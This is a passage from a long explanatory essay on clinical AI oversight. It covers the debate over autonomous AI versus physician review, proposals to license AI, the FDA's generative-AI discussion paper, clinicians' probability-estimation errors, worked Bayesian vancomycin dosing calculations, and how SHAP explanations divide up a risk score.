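The nurse is least able to meet these standards, although the hospital may be relying on her most. The monitoring team has the knowledge she lacks, but it can't help tonight's patient whose fever began during a transfusion. Moving oversight to the organisation therefore leaves the clinician with a smaller oversight role, but doesn't remove it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to plan for the four conditions from a system's purchase until its retirement. A hospital would then at least have to recognise, before buying the system, that nobody on the night shift could meet them.

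### When a reviewer might make care worse

In the longer term, Price would go further. He wants developers to test systems with minimal oversight from clinicians, so that clinics with little medical expertise can use them, and he wants experts to audit random samples afterwards. His reasons are largely practical, since a clinic without a specialist can't have one review the software.

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla make a stronger claim in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026). They argue that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently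 better than doctors alone at a task, it will be better than the two together, because doctors' corrections will make good decisions worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies they cite for the first step.

| System and setting | AI | Physicians |
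|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations: favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3, complex written-up cases: correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system, 56 difficult cases on a fixed budget: correct diagnosis | About four times as often as physicians | – |
| Voice-based AI adjusting insulin in type 2 diabetes, randomised trial: median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

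The Microsoft comparison was unequal because the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. All four studies compare AI with physicians, so they can't show what happens when a physician reviews the AI's answer. For evidence on that, Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Where people alone had outperformed AI, combining the two improved results. Where AI alone had done better, adding a person made results significantly worse than AI alone. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This is weaker evidence for their claim, because a reviewer who adds nothing wastes time but doesn't endanger patients.

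They offer two explanations. The first is that people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice in roughly three-quarters of studies, even after learning that it was more accurate, and highly trained experts did so most. The second is that physicians may lose skills they no longer practise, as researchers have found among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. In 10,000 cases, a reviewer would have 10 errors to correct and 9,990 sound decisions to leave alone. Whether the review helps depends on how well the doctor can tell the errors from the sound decisions.

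Loss of skill is another reason not to remove doctors. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need capable doctors when a cyberattack or power cut takes the computers offline. Doctors who no longer make diagnoses themselves will be least prepared to take over.

### What physicians reply

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, responded that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies weren't based on real-world medicine. Emanuel and colleagues concede that few of the studies were, and say the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment discourages such tests. They also acknowledge a few studies since 2024 in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

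A simulated case leaves out some of the problems clinicians are supposed to catch. Whoever writes the case decides the correct answer and supplies the facts needed to reach it. On a real ward, the chart may give the wrong time for last night's dose, and the patient may be too confused to correct it.

Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Hospitals have learned over decades of quality improvement that performing better on a measurable process doesn't always help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where decision support from a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failure. This is a good warning against judging AI by ratings of its history-taking. It doesn't refute Emanuel's position, though, because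 the Kenyan clinicians used the AI as an aid, and Emanuel could blame the result on combining clinicians with AI, which he distrusts.

Both sides have interests at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association (AMA) represents physicians, whose work autonomous AI would take over. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians have to be in the loop and that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether physicians or AI perform the test better.

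### A licence in place of case-by-case review

If nobody reviews each case, there must be another way to establish that the software is fit to act. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel propose licensing the software much as states license doctors. Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians.

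The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, as a resident does, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the system.

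Clinicians still read cases one at a time during the supervised period, but their combined findings give an estimate of the error rate. If they read 500 cases, for example, and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 0.6% (3 divided by 500). A doctor who approves the occasional recommendation in a busy clinic never gets such a definite estimate.

The comparison between licensing software and licensing doctors fails when the software changes. A doctor who passes her exams in May changes little by July, but a developer may have replaced the model by then. Under yearly renewal, clinicians would be using the new version on the basis of the old version's test results, unless the licence covered only a particular version or required new tests after each update.

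Supporting licensing doesn't require believing that doctors make AI worse. Wachter co-wrote both the 2024 article on vigilance and the licensing proposal, yet he thinks AI-aided physicians will provide the best care and AI alone will be medicine's "economy class," a view that Emanuel and colleagues specifically reject. Even if he is right, AI alone may still be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait weeks or drive for hours to see a doctor.

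### The FDA asks for advice

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) also raised the idea of licensing AI, noting that most of the tools the FDA had cleared performed narrow, well-defined tasks. The agency took up a related idea in an August 18 discussion paper on generative AI, software that produces new text, images or audio. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

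*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) rates each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, in four steps: giving information without directing anyone, directing a person to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm an incorrect output could do. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat and software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke might be equally independent, but a mistake by the stroke software could kill the patient within hours.

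The FDA is also considering a competency assessment inspired by the training of doctors. Developers would first run the device on standard tests of clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. They would then test the finished product using real patients' past data, hidden use alongside normal care, actors playing patients, or a prospective study. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before for other devices but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

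None of this is policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA's paper leaves open which functions count as devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require.

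The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria for placing a device on them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of "competency", which might imply human-like ability. Some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

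### Who should answer for an error

Groups representing hospitals and doctors used the consultation to ask the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, as Vaidya (2026) reported on October 22 in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an issue brief, published soon afterwards, in which the AMA gave distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argued that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much is outside their control.

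State medical boards have tended to place responsibility on the individual clinician. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from decision support tools. He thought responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

Ehrenfeld's test assigns different errors in a vancomycin dose to different parties. If a nurse gives the evening dose two hours late and nobody corrects the chart, only the ward staff can catch the mistake. If small changes in sample timing change the estimate a lot, as Hughes and colleagues found with the Carreno model, the developer is best placed to discover it. If a population model fits a hospital's patients badly, the hospital has the blood levels needed to detect the problem. Making any one party responsible for all these errors would give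 the others less reason to check.

### What carries over to risk scores and dosing programs

Much of the second half of this debate is about language models. The worries about time, attention and uneven liability also apply to sepsis scores, but the conclusions don't automatically carry over. Zhang and colleagues had such scores in mind from the start, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues include emergency-department risk scores, which hospitals often develop themselves without regulation.

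The FDA's two scales are useful here too, although the paper covers only generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, the least independent kind of software includes a score that predicts a future cardiovascular event. But a score can become an instruction when someone attaches a cutoff and a protocol to it. In the UK ovarian trial, the same ROCA calculation could lead to a repeat blood test or, above 1 in 5, to a recommendation for surgery. Rating the software alone would not capture that difference. Bergman similarly thinks federal reviews of AI models are at the wrong level, because the clinical risk arises where someone deploys the system.

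That trial also shows that software can reasonably order another blood test with little review, because a false alarm then means only a needle and some worry. Surgery needs more review. Of the 147 women with a high calculated risk but no abnormality on ultrasound, 132 didn't have cancer, so operating on all of them automatically would have harmed many healthy women.

Emanuel's argument that human correction makes results worse applies only where the software alone is better than the clinician alone. Nobody has shown that for sepsis alerts. Any benefit from these alerts depends on someone examining the patient afterward. If a hospital instead gave antibiotics to every patient flagged by Epic's current model at the cutoff tested in Boston, it would treat about six patients without sepsis for each one who had it, and would still miss 38% of cases.

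Dosing software is a better candidate for acting alone. The insulin trial involved real patients, and repeated glucose readings can show within days whether a dose is too high or too low. Vancomycin levels give similar feedback, but less often, and each measurement requires a blood draw.

The licensing exams would be pointless for a program that only doses vancomycin, but a supervised trial period, a defined scope and an expiry date would all make sense. A hospital might let the program adjust doses for adults with stable kidney function, and require a pharmacist's approval for anyone whose creatinine was rising or whose blood levels the model fitted badly. Even then, the program would rely on whatever dose times were in the record, whereas a language model taking a history can check whether the evening dose was late. Before removing the pharmacist's check, the hospital would need another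 way to confirm dose times, such as having the infusion pump record them.

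## Whether clinicians can challenge a calculated probability

A pharmacist can catch a bad input by learning that a nurse gave the evening dose late, but disputing the result itself is harder. If a program puts a patient's risk at 5% and the doctor suspects that 20% is closer, she needs her own estimate to compare with the program's. Studies of how doctors make such estimates aren't encouraging.

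### Estimates that start too high

In 2014 Arjun Manrai and colleagues asked 61 physicians, other staff and medical students at one hospital about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. The answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there would be about 50 false positives and at most one true case. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that only 14 of the 61 answered correctly, including 6 of the 25 attending (senior) physicians. The most common answer was 95%.

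Answers to a quiz about an unnamed disease may not reflect how clinicians estimate probability in practice. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues therefore described four ordinary patients to 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors still in training. The practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published evidence.

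| Patient | Before the test: median answer (evidence) | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 35 with symptoms of pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Woman of 45 with no symptoms, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Woman of 43 with atypical chest pain, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
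| Man of 65 with foul-smelling urine but no other urinary symptoms, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Every median estimate was too high. The errors would have affected treatment too, since 72.5% of the practitioners would have given antibiotics for pneumonia after a negative X-ray. Attending physicians did little better than trainees.

The mistakes had two sources. For the mammogram, most of the error came from the starting risk. According to the evidence, a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 13 to 33. Applied to a starting risk of 5%, that gives between 41% and 63%, so the median answer of 50% followed reasonably from a wrong starting risk. For the stress test, practitioners greatly overestimated the effect of a positive result. It should multiply the odds by 2 to 2.7, but the typical practitioner's answers for the risk before and after the test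 implied a factor of 21. Even from a correct starting risk of 3%, that factor would give 39% instead of about 7%.

Telling people the base rate doesn't prevent the second kind of error. Morgan and colleagues also asked a version of Manrai's question that stated the prevalence, the specificity and a sensitivity of 100%. The median answer was again 95%.

Researchers have found similar results outside the United States. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports on interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul in 2021 and 2022, covering three cancer screening cases and three infections. The physicians overestimated the probability of disease in all six. Their estimates were most accurate for COVID-19 after a positive test and least accurate for cervical cancer before any test.

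None of these studies showed doctors a program's output, so applying their findings to decision support is an inference. Suppose a program calculates that a woman with a positive mammogram has a 5% probability of breast cancer, which is about right. A doctor who expects 50% will think the program is broken, but she will see nothing wrong if a fault makes it display 50%. She would then object mainly to correct outputs.

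Participants told Morgan and colleagues that they often don't think in probabilities at all. A doctor who can't estimate the probability of pneumonia may still recognise which patients are getting worse. She can use that skill to question whether a recommendation suits the patient, but not to tell a 3% risk from a 9% one.

### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

This kind of problem is easier when it is stated in whole numbers of people, as in the earlier example of 1,000 screened patients. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies when they reflect the base rate. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* credits Gigerenzer and Hoffrage with showing in 1995 that natural frequencies help people reason with Bayes' rule.

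Natural frequencies help, but most clinicians in one online survey still got the answer wrong when they were used. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* collected 681 answers to a similar problem whose solution was 26%, and counted anything within five percentage points as correct. Of the clinicians who saw the problem as conditional probabilities, 9% solved it, compared with 21% of those who saw it as natural frequencies.

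Few deployed systems use natural frequencies. In the review of 130 systems by Gray and colleagues, six used them, 68 presented a probability with no indication of how uncertain it was, and four put an interval around the probability. The developers of only one system tested how an expression of uncertainty, an "unsure" category, affected decisions.

A percentage alone can leave it unclear what the number refers to. The reviewers entered a 54-year-old woman's details into BASH-GN, a tool that assesses the risk of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The tool returned 30.9% and "low risk". This could mean that 31% of similar patients have sleep apnoea, that the woman has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep. A doctor needs to know which meaning is intended before she can dispute the figure. The tool also gave no interval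 to show how precise the estimate was. A range of 29% to 33% would suggest a stable estimate, while a range of 5% to 95% would be a reason not to rely on it.

"Out of 100 patients like her, 31 have sleep apnoea" would make clear what the probability means, but it wouldn't let the doctor check the figure. The survey gave clinicians the inputs to a calculation and asked for the result, whereas decision support usually gives them the result without the inputs. To challenge the result, a doctor would need at least the risk the program started from and how much the main findings changed it.

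### Why experience can't confirm a small risk

Perhaps a doctor could do without the ingredients and judge the program by what happens to her patients. For small risks she will never see enough of them. The number of patients needed to pin down a risk is approximately

n = 1.96² × risk × (1 − risk) ÷ margin²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence. To confirm a 1% risk to within half a percentage point:

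n = 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.005² = about 1,500

A clinician would need to follow 1,500 comparable patients until their outcomes were known just to establish that the risk lies between 0.5% and 1.5%. At three patients a week, that would take about ten years, and by then the treatment, the patient population and probably the software would have changed.

Smaller samples can make a program look more or less accurate than it is. Suppose a doctor has seen 50 patients whom the program put at 1%, and none of them had the event. That will happen 61% of the time if the program is right, but also 22% of the time if the true risk is 3%, so her experience is only weak evidence that the program is right. If the 1% is correct, about 18% of doctors with 20 such patients each will still see at least one event. The risk will look like 5% or more to those doctors, who are also the most likely to remember their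 cases.

Predictions of more common outcomes are easier to check. Confirming a 10% risk to within five percentage points takes about 140 patients, which a busy specialist might see in a year. She would still have to record every prediction and outcome, because she couldn't keep an accurate tally from memory.

### Estimating how fast one patient clears vancomycin

Vancomycin dosing is about the most favourable case for a clinician who wants to challenge a program's calculation. The program estimates the patient's clearance, and the daily dose divided by clearance gives the exposure (AUC). The target AUC is 400 to 600 mg·h/L.

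An invented patient receives 2,000 mg of vancomycin a day. From weight, age and kidney function, the population model expects a clearance of 4 litres an hour, which would give an AUC of 500. The model's spread between patients is 0.3 on the natural log scale, so about two-thirds of similar patients have a clearance between 3.0 and 5.4. These values are realistic. *Implementing Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models* (Mena, Garcia and Bustos, 2023) applied three published models to the same 15 intensive care patients and reported average clearances of 3.7, 4.3 and 4.7 litres an hour. The models' spreads between patients were roughly 30% to 40%.

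Then the laboratory reports a blood level that is higher than expected. Taken alone, it implies a clearance of only 2.5. That figure is uncertain too, because of laboratory error, inexact sampling times and the model's simplifications, so give it a spread of 0.2. The program weights each source by one divided by its spread squared:

weight on the measurement = (1 ÷ 0.2²) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.2² + 1 ÷ 0.3²) = 25 ÷ 36.1 = 0.69

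The prior gets the remaining 0.31. The logarithms of 4 and 2.5 are 1.386 and 0.916, so

posterior = 0.31 × 1.386 + 0.69 × 0.916 = 1.06, or about 2.9 litres an hour

| Basis of the estimate | Clearance (L/h) | AUC on 2,000 mg a day | Daily dose for an AUC of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population prior alone | 4.0 | 500 | 2,000 mg |
| Prior and measurement | 2.9 | 690 | 1,450 mg |
| Measurement alone | 2.5 | 800 | 1,250 mg |

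The posterior's spread is √(1 ÷ 36.1), or 0.17, so the chance that the AUC is above 600 is about 80%. The pharmacist should lower the dose, but by less than if they relied on the blood level alone.

Real programs have to estimate more than clearance, because a drug's blood level also depends on the volume it spreads through. *A Free Open-Source Bayesian Vancomycin Dosing App for Adults* (Oommen, Thommandram and colleagues, 2022) describes VancoCalc, a program that therefore tries many pairs of values for clearance and volume.

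Some programs also display the remaining uncertainty. The InsightRX screen described in *Model-Informed Precision Dosing of Vancomycin in Hospitalized Children* shows the probability that the AUC will exceed 400 and that the level before the next dose will be above 20 mg/L. It lists the predicted exposure for doses 15% and 30% higher and lower, and lets the pharmacist correct the patient's data or try any other dose.

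Even the prior is open to inspection. In a widely used model by Goti and colleagues, whose equations Mena and colleagues reproduce, the expected vancomycin clearance for someone not on dialysis is

4.5 × (creatinine clearance ÷ 120)^0.8

Creatinine clearance is a standard estimate of kidney function in millilitres a minute. In the example, the formula predicts 4 litres an hour from a creatinine clearance of 104. It would predict the measured 2.5 litres an hour if creatinine clearance were about 58. So the pharmacist can ask the ward specifically whether this patient's kidneys have got worse since the last creatinine test.

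### Waiting for the next blood level

The simplest check is to compare the program's next prediction with the measured level. Suppose the pharmacist cuts the dose to 1,450 mg a day and gives it as a continuous infusion. The level should settle at the hourly dose divided by clearance, about 21 mg/L. Allowing for uncertainty in both the clearance and the new measurement, about two in three measured levels should fall between 16 and 27 mg/L. A result of 23 is therefore no cause for concern, but 40 means that something is wrong, perhaps with the infusion rate, the sampling or the patient's kidneys.

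That range is wide, but real predictions are about as imprecise. *Systematic Comparison of Hospital-Wide Standard and Model-Based Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin* (Gastmans, Dreesen and colleagues, 2022) used 308 pairs of consecutive vancomycin levels from 154 adults in Leuven, predicting the second level in each pair from the first. The typical error was 25% to 28%, both for the Goti model and for four methods that select or average among seven models. Errors largely cancelled out across the group, with an average bias between −5% and 3%, but only 38% to 46% of individual predictions met the hospital's standard of being within 2 mg/L for levels under 20 mg/L and within 10% for higher ones.

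A pharmacist needs to know how large a model's errors usually are before she concludes much from one wrong prediction. In *Bayesian model-guided antimicrobial therapy in pediatrics*, Bunn, Gobburu and Floryance (2023) describe a 16-year-old girl for whom their company's program predicted a drug level of 10.3 mg/L, 36% higher than the 7.6 mg/L the laboratory measured. Compared with the Leuven results, that error is fairly ordinary, and it doesn't prove that the model is wrong for this patient.

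Large errors are more informative. When Oommen and colleagues used the first blood level from each of 52 Ontario patients to predict the second, VancoCalc was typically off by about 3 mg/L. Two predictions had much larger errors, one for a critically ill patient and one, off by 23 mg/L, for a patient with severe obesity. The researchers found no explanation beyond the patients' conditions. The program had used its model for severe obesity for only that one patient in the study, so a pharmacist could hardly have anticipated the error from the study's results, but the second blood level would have revealed it.

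A prediction made in advance is a stricter test than the program's own grade for how well its model fits, because the grade compares each measured drug level with a curve that the program has already adjusted to match it. Bayraktar, Kaşıkcı and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective feasibility study evaluating the implementation of model-informed precision dosing*, used InsightRX for critically ill children in Türkiye. In the group whose vancomycin doses followed the model, the fit was good for 7 of 10 children at the first level and for all 6 who had a second, but these numbers are tiny. A clinical pharmacist ran the program and looked up the maximum dose in a separate drug database before anyone acted on a recommendation, which is an easy precaution against the worst errors.

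### Calculating exposure without a population

The pharmacist can also work out how fast the drug is disappearing from this patient's blood without using other people's data, if she has two drug levels from the same dosing interval.

Suppose the patient receives 1,000 mg over one hour, every 12 hours. The level is 43 mg/L at the end of the infusion and 25 just before the next dose, 11 hours later (invented figures, and a slightly simplified version of the method). The rate of elimination is

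ln(43 ÷ 25) ÷ 11 = 0.049 per hour

The exposure while the level falls is (43 − 25) ÷ 0.049, or about 365. The hour of infusion adds about 34, the average of 25 and 43. The total is 399 for each interval, or about 800 for the day.

The Bayesian estimate was 690. The difference of 110 between the two estimates is the effect of the prior. It doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth, but that hardly matters here, because both are well above 600 and the dose should be lowered either way. If the two methods had given 560 and 650, the pharmacist would have had to resolve the disagreement, because only one of those figures is above 600.

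Patanwala, Spremo and colleagues (2022), in *Discrepancies Between Bayesian Vancomycin Models Can Affect Clinical Decisions*, treat the two-level calculation as the reference standard. They cite a study of 978 patients in which Bayesian estimates and the equations put the patient on the same side of the dosing cutoffs in 87.4% of cases when the Bayesian program had two levels, and in 76.8% when it had one. Their hospital in Sydney had decided against Bayesian software and was moving its intensive care unit to the two-level method.

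The equations require an extra blood sample, and Alnezary and colleagues explain that the pharmacist has to wait until the drug level has settled, around the third or fourth dose. A Bayesian program can use a single level from the first day or two. For a patient with a dangerous infection, getting an estimate sooner may matter more than getting one that doesn't depend on the prior.

The second method isn't fully independent either. Both use the same laboratory and the same recorded times, and Mena and colleagues cite a finding that staff may make errors in taking as many as 61.5% of samples meant for just before a dose. A wrong time in the chart distorts both results, so agreement between them can't rule out that error. Sample timing also affects the estimates when it is recorded correctly. *Assessing the accuracy of two Bayesian forecasting programs* compared estimates from a single drug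 level with exposure measured from intensive sampling in 22 adults. The programs generally overestimated exposure when using early samples and underestimated it when using samples taken more than four hours after the infusion.

### Asking whose data the model came from

If the prior comes from people unlike the patient, the first doses will be wrong, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the error. The choice of model greatly affects the result. Mena and colleagues write that the calculated attainment of the exposure target differed more than threefold across 31 published vancomycin models.

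The comparison they describe is *Towards precision dosing of vancomycin* (Broeker, Nardecchia and colleagues, 2019), which tested all 31 models on the same 292 hospital patients. Its abstract gives prediction errors rather than the threefold figure. Before any blood level was entered, the models' typical error ranged from 44% to 137%. The Goti model performed best, and Broeker and colleagues warn that the less accurate models distorted AUC predictions enough to risk inappropriate doses. A more recent conference abstract, *Assessing vancomycin PK model performance across trough and AUC based targets*, found an even wider spread for starting doses, with 7.3% to 44.4% of patients meeting the AUC target, depending on the model.

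Measuring blood levels narrows these differences but does not remove them. Patanwala and colleagues applied three respected models to 466 levels from 188 intensive care patients, using one level at a time. All three agreed on whether exposure was too low, on target or too high in only 48% of cases. In 24% of cases, the Goti model estimated that exposure was on target while another model, by Colin and colleagues, estimated that it was above 600. A pharmacist relying on the Colin model would have reduced the dose in those cases, while one relying on the Goti model would have left it unchanged.

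Patanwala and colleagues therefore suggest running a second model, which some programs allow without re-entering the patient's data. If one model estimates that the patient is below target and the other that he is within it, the researchers would raise the dose when the infection is severe or he is deteriorating. However, they had no true exposure to compare the estimates with, so two models could agree because they share the same error.

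A model's label may not fully describe its source population. A model for "adults" may come from people with healthy kidneys, and a model for intensive care may include few obese patients. VancoCalc chooses among four models using published cutoffs for critical illness, weight and body mass index, so a pharmacist can see which group the program has put a patient in and override a classification of critical illness. Some patients fit none of the usual groups. *Towards precision dosing of vancomycin in patients with allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell* reports that only one of 21 published models tested on stem-cell transplant recipients had a median error within 10% before the first blood level.

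A model's estimate can also depend on how the laboratory measures creatinine. *Vancomycin AUC24 Estimation for Children with Bayesian Forecasting and First-Order Equations* describes researchers in Finland who ran one children's model twice, first with their own laboratory's creatinine values and then with those values converted to match a different laboratory method. In that model, a hypothetical reading of 0.6 mg/dL instead of 0.4 would lower the estimated clearance by 14%. Few clinicians would think to ask which method the original study had used.

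A hospital can answer the question more directly by testing a model on its own past patients. When the Stanford children's hospital did this before adopting InsightRX, 82% of the model's predictions for children were within 25% of the measured level.

### What most risk scores lack

Clinicians can check vancomycin estimates partly because the mechanism is known. The amount of drug leaving the body has to balance the amount going in, and the kidneys remove most of it. A pharmacist who sees the estimated clearance rise while the patient's kidneys are failing knows that something is wrong without examining the software. Feedback also comes from the same patient, usually within a day or two. There is also a second method that needs no population data.

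These checks cover only drug exposure. Predicting whether an AUC of 500 will cure this patient's infection relies on evidence from groups of patients, and specialists still dispute how good the evidence for the target is.

More fundamentally, clearance is a property of the patient that can be measured more and more accurately, while a 10% risk of sepsis is not. If the nurse acts on the alert, her treatment may prevent the outcome that would have supported the score. Epic's sepsis model also relies only on patterns in patients' records, not on a balance equation. A hospital could run a competing score beside it, but if one gave a high risk and the other a low one, no blood test would show which was right.

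Long-range scores are even harder for a clinician to check. QRISK3, a British calculator that Gray and colleagues describe, estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. It presents the result well, as a percentage, a natural frequency and a picture of 100 people. But a doctor who uses it today would have to wait until 2036 to learn how one patient fared, and would need hundreds more patients to learn whether the percentage was right.

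Doctors are in a better position with scores for a disease the patient may already have, because they can often order a definitive test. A sleep study would show whether the woman with the 31% score has sleep apnoea. It wouldn't show that 31% was the right number, but she and her doctor would no longer need the score.

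## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs

A doctor who can't order a definitive test may look to the program for reasons to believe or doubt its score, and many programs offer post hoc explanations. An explanation could help her notice that a mistyped laboratory result has inflated the score, but it could also make her more confident in a score that is wrong.

### What an explanation looks like

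Suppose a program gives a hospital patient a 40% risk of needing dialysis within a week, and raises an alert because its cutoff is 25%. (All the figures for this patient are invented.)

A feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to the result. It might assign 17 percentage points of a patient's risk to her latest creatinine (a kidney marker) and 13 to its trend. For an image, the usual attribution is a heatmap.

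A counterfactual is a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the result. For example, the program might report that it would not have raised an alert if the latest creatinine had been 150 µmol/L instead of 210. This gives the doctor some idea of how far the patient is from the cutoff, which an attribution doesn't. But changing the latest creatinine would also change the trend, so a counterfactual that alters only one may describe a combination of values that no patient could have.

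An example-based explanation shows similar past patients. If 7 of the 20 most similar patients (35%) needed dialysis, that is close to the stated risk of 40%. Attributions and counterfactuals describe only the model, but these cases show what happened to real people. They are still weak evidence, because with only 20 patients the underlying risk could be from about 15% to 59%.

A language model can also write out reasons in ordinary sentences, either for another program's result or for its own.

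Most of the research is about attributions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of results from medical images. Attributions appeared in 37 of them, and counterfactuals and example cases, which the review groups together, appeared in 11.

### How SHAP divides up a risk

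In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) call SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) probably the most widely used explanation method. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Because a player's contribution can depend on who has already joined, the rule averages it over every order in which the team could have formed. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, or features, and the winnings are the change in predicted risk.

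For the dialysis patient, the method needs four predictions:

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| Latest creatinine only | 20% |
| Trend only | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

The latest creatinine adds 10 percentage points if it comes first (from 10% to 20%) and 24 if it comes after the trend (from 16% to 40%), for an average of 17. The trend adds 6 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, for an average of 13. The two averages add up to the 30 points between 10% and 40%.

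With n features, the attribution for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the risk the model predicts from those features alone. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, each set gets a weight of one half. With the 66 features in Epic's sepsis model, there are about 74 quintillion sets, so software has to use shortcuts or sampling.

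These SHAP values don't show how the two features interact. On their own, the latest creatinine adds 10 points and the trend adds 6, which would raise the risk from 10% to 26%. The other 14 points arise only when both are present, and SHAP gives half of them to each feature, for totals of 17 and 13. A model without this interaction could have the same SHAP values if it predicted 27% from the latest creatinine alone, 23% from the trend alone and 40% from both.

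This matters if the doctor discovers that the trend is false, perhaps because an earlier sample came from another patient. She might subtract the trend's 13 points and get 27%, which is still above the 25% cutoff. But without the trend, the program would have predicted 20% and not alerted her. She should correct the record and run the program again.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used an extension of the method that reports pairs of features separately. For the dialysis patient, it would give 10 points to the latest creatinine, 6 to the trend and 14 to the combination. This is more informative, but 66 features form 2,145 pairs, and a doctor will look at only a few of them.

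Neither version lets the doctor check the starting risk. The 10% comes from the patients the developer used, and the doctor would see the same attributions if the right figure for this hospital were 5%. The attributions would also stay the same if the hospital raised the cutoff to 45%, although the alert would disappear. An attribution can show that the model relied heavily on creatinine, but not whether that reliance was justified.

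### When the measurements overlap

To predict the risk from the latest creatinine alone, the software has to fill in the missing trend. It can use the trends of all patients, or only those of patients with a similar latest creatinine. The choice can change the explanation a great deal when a model uses repeated measurements, because these measurements tend to rise and fall together.

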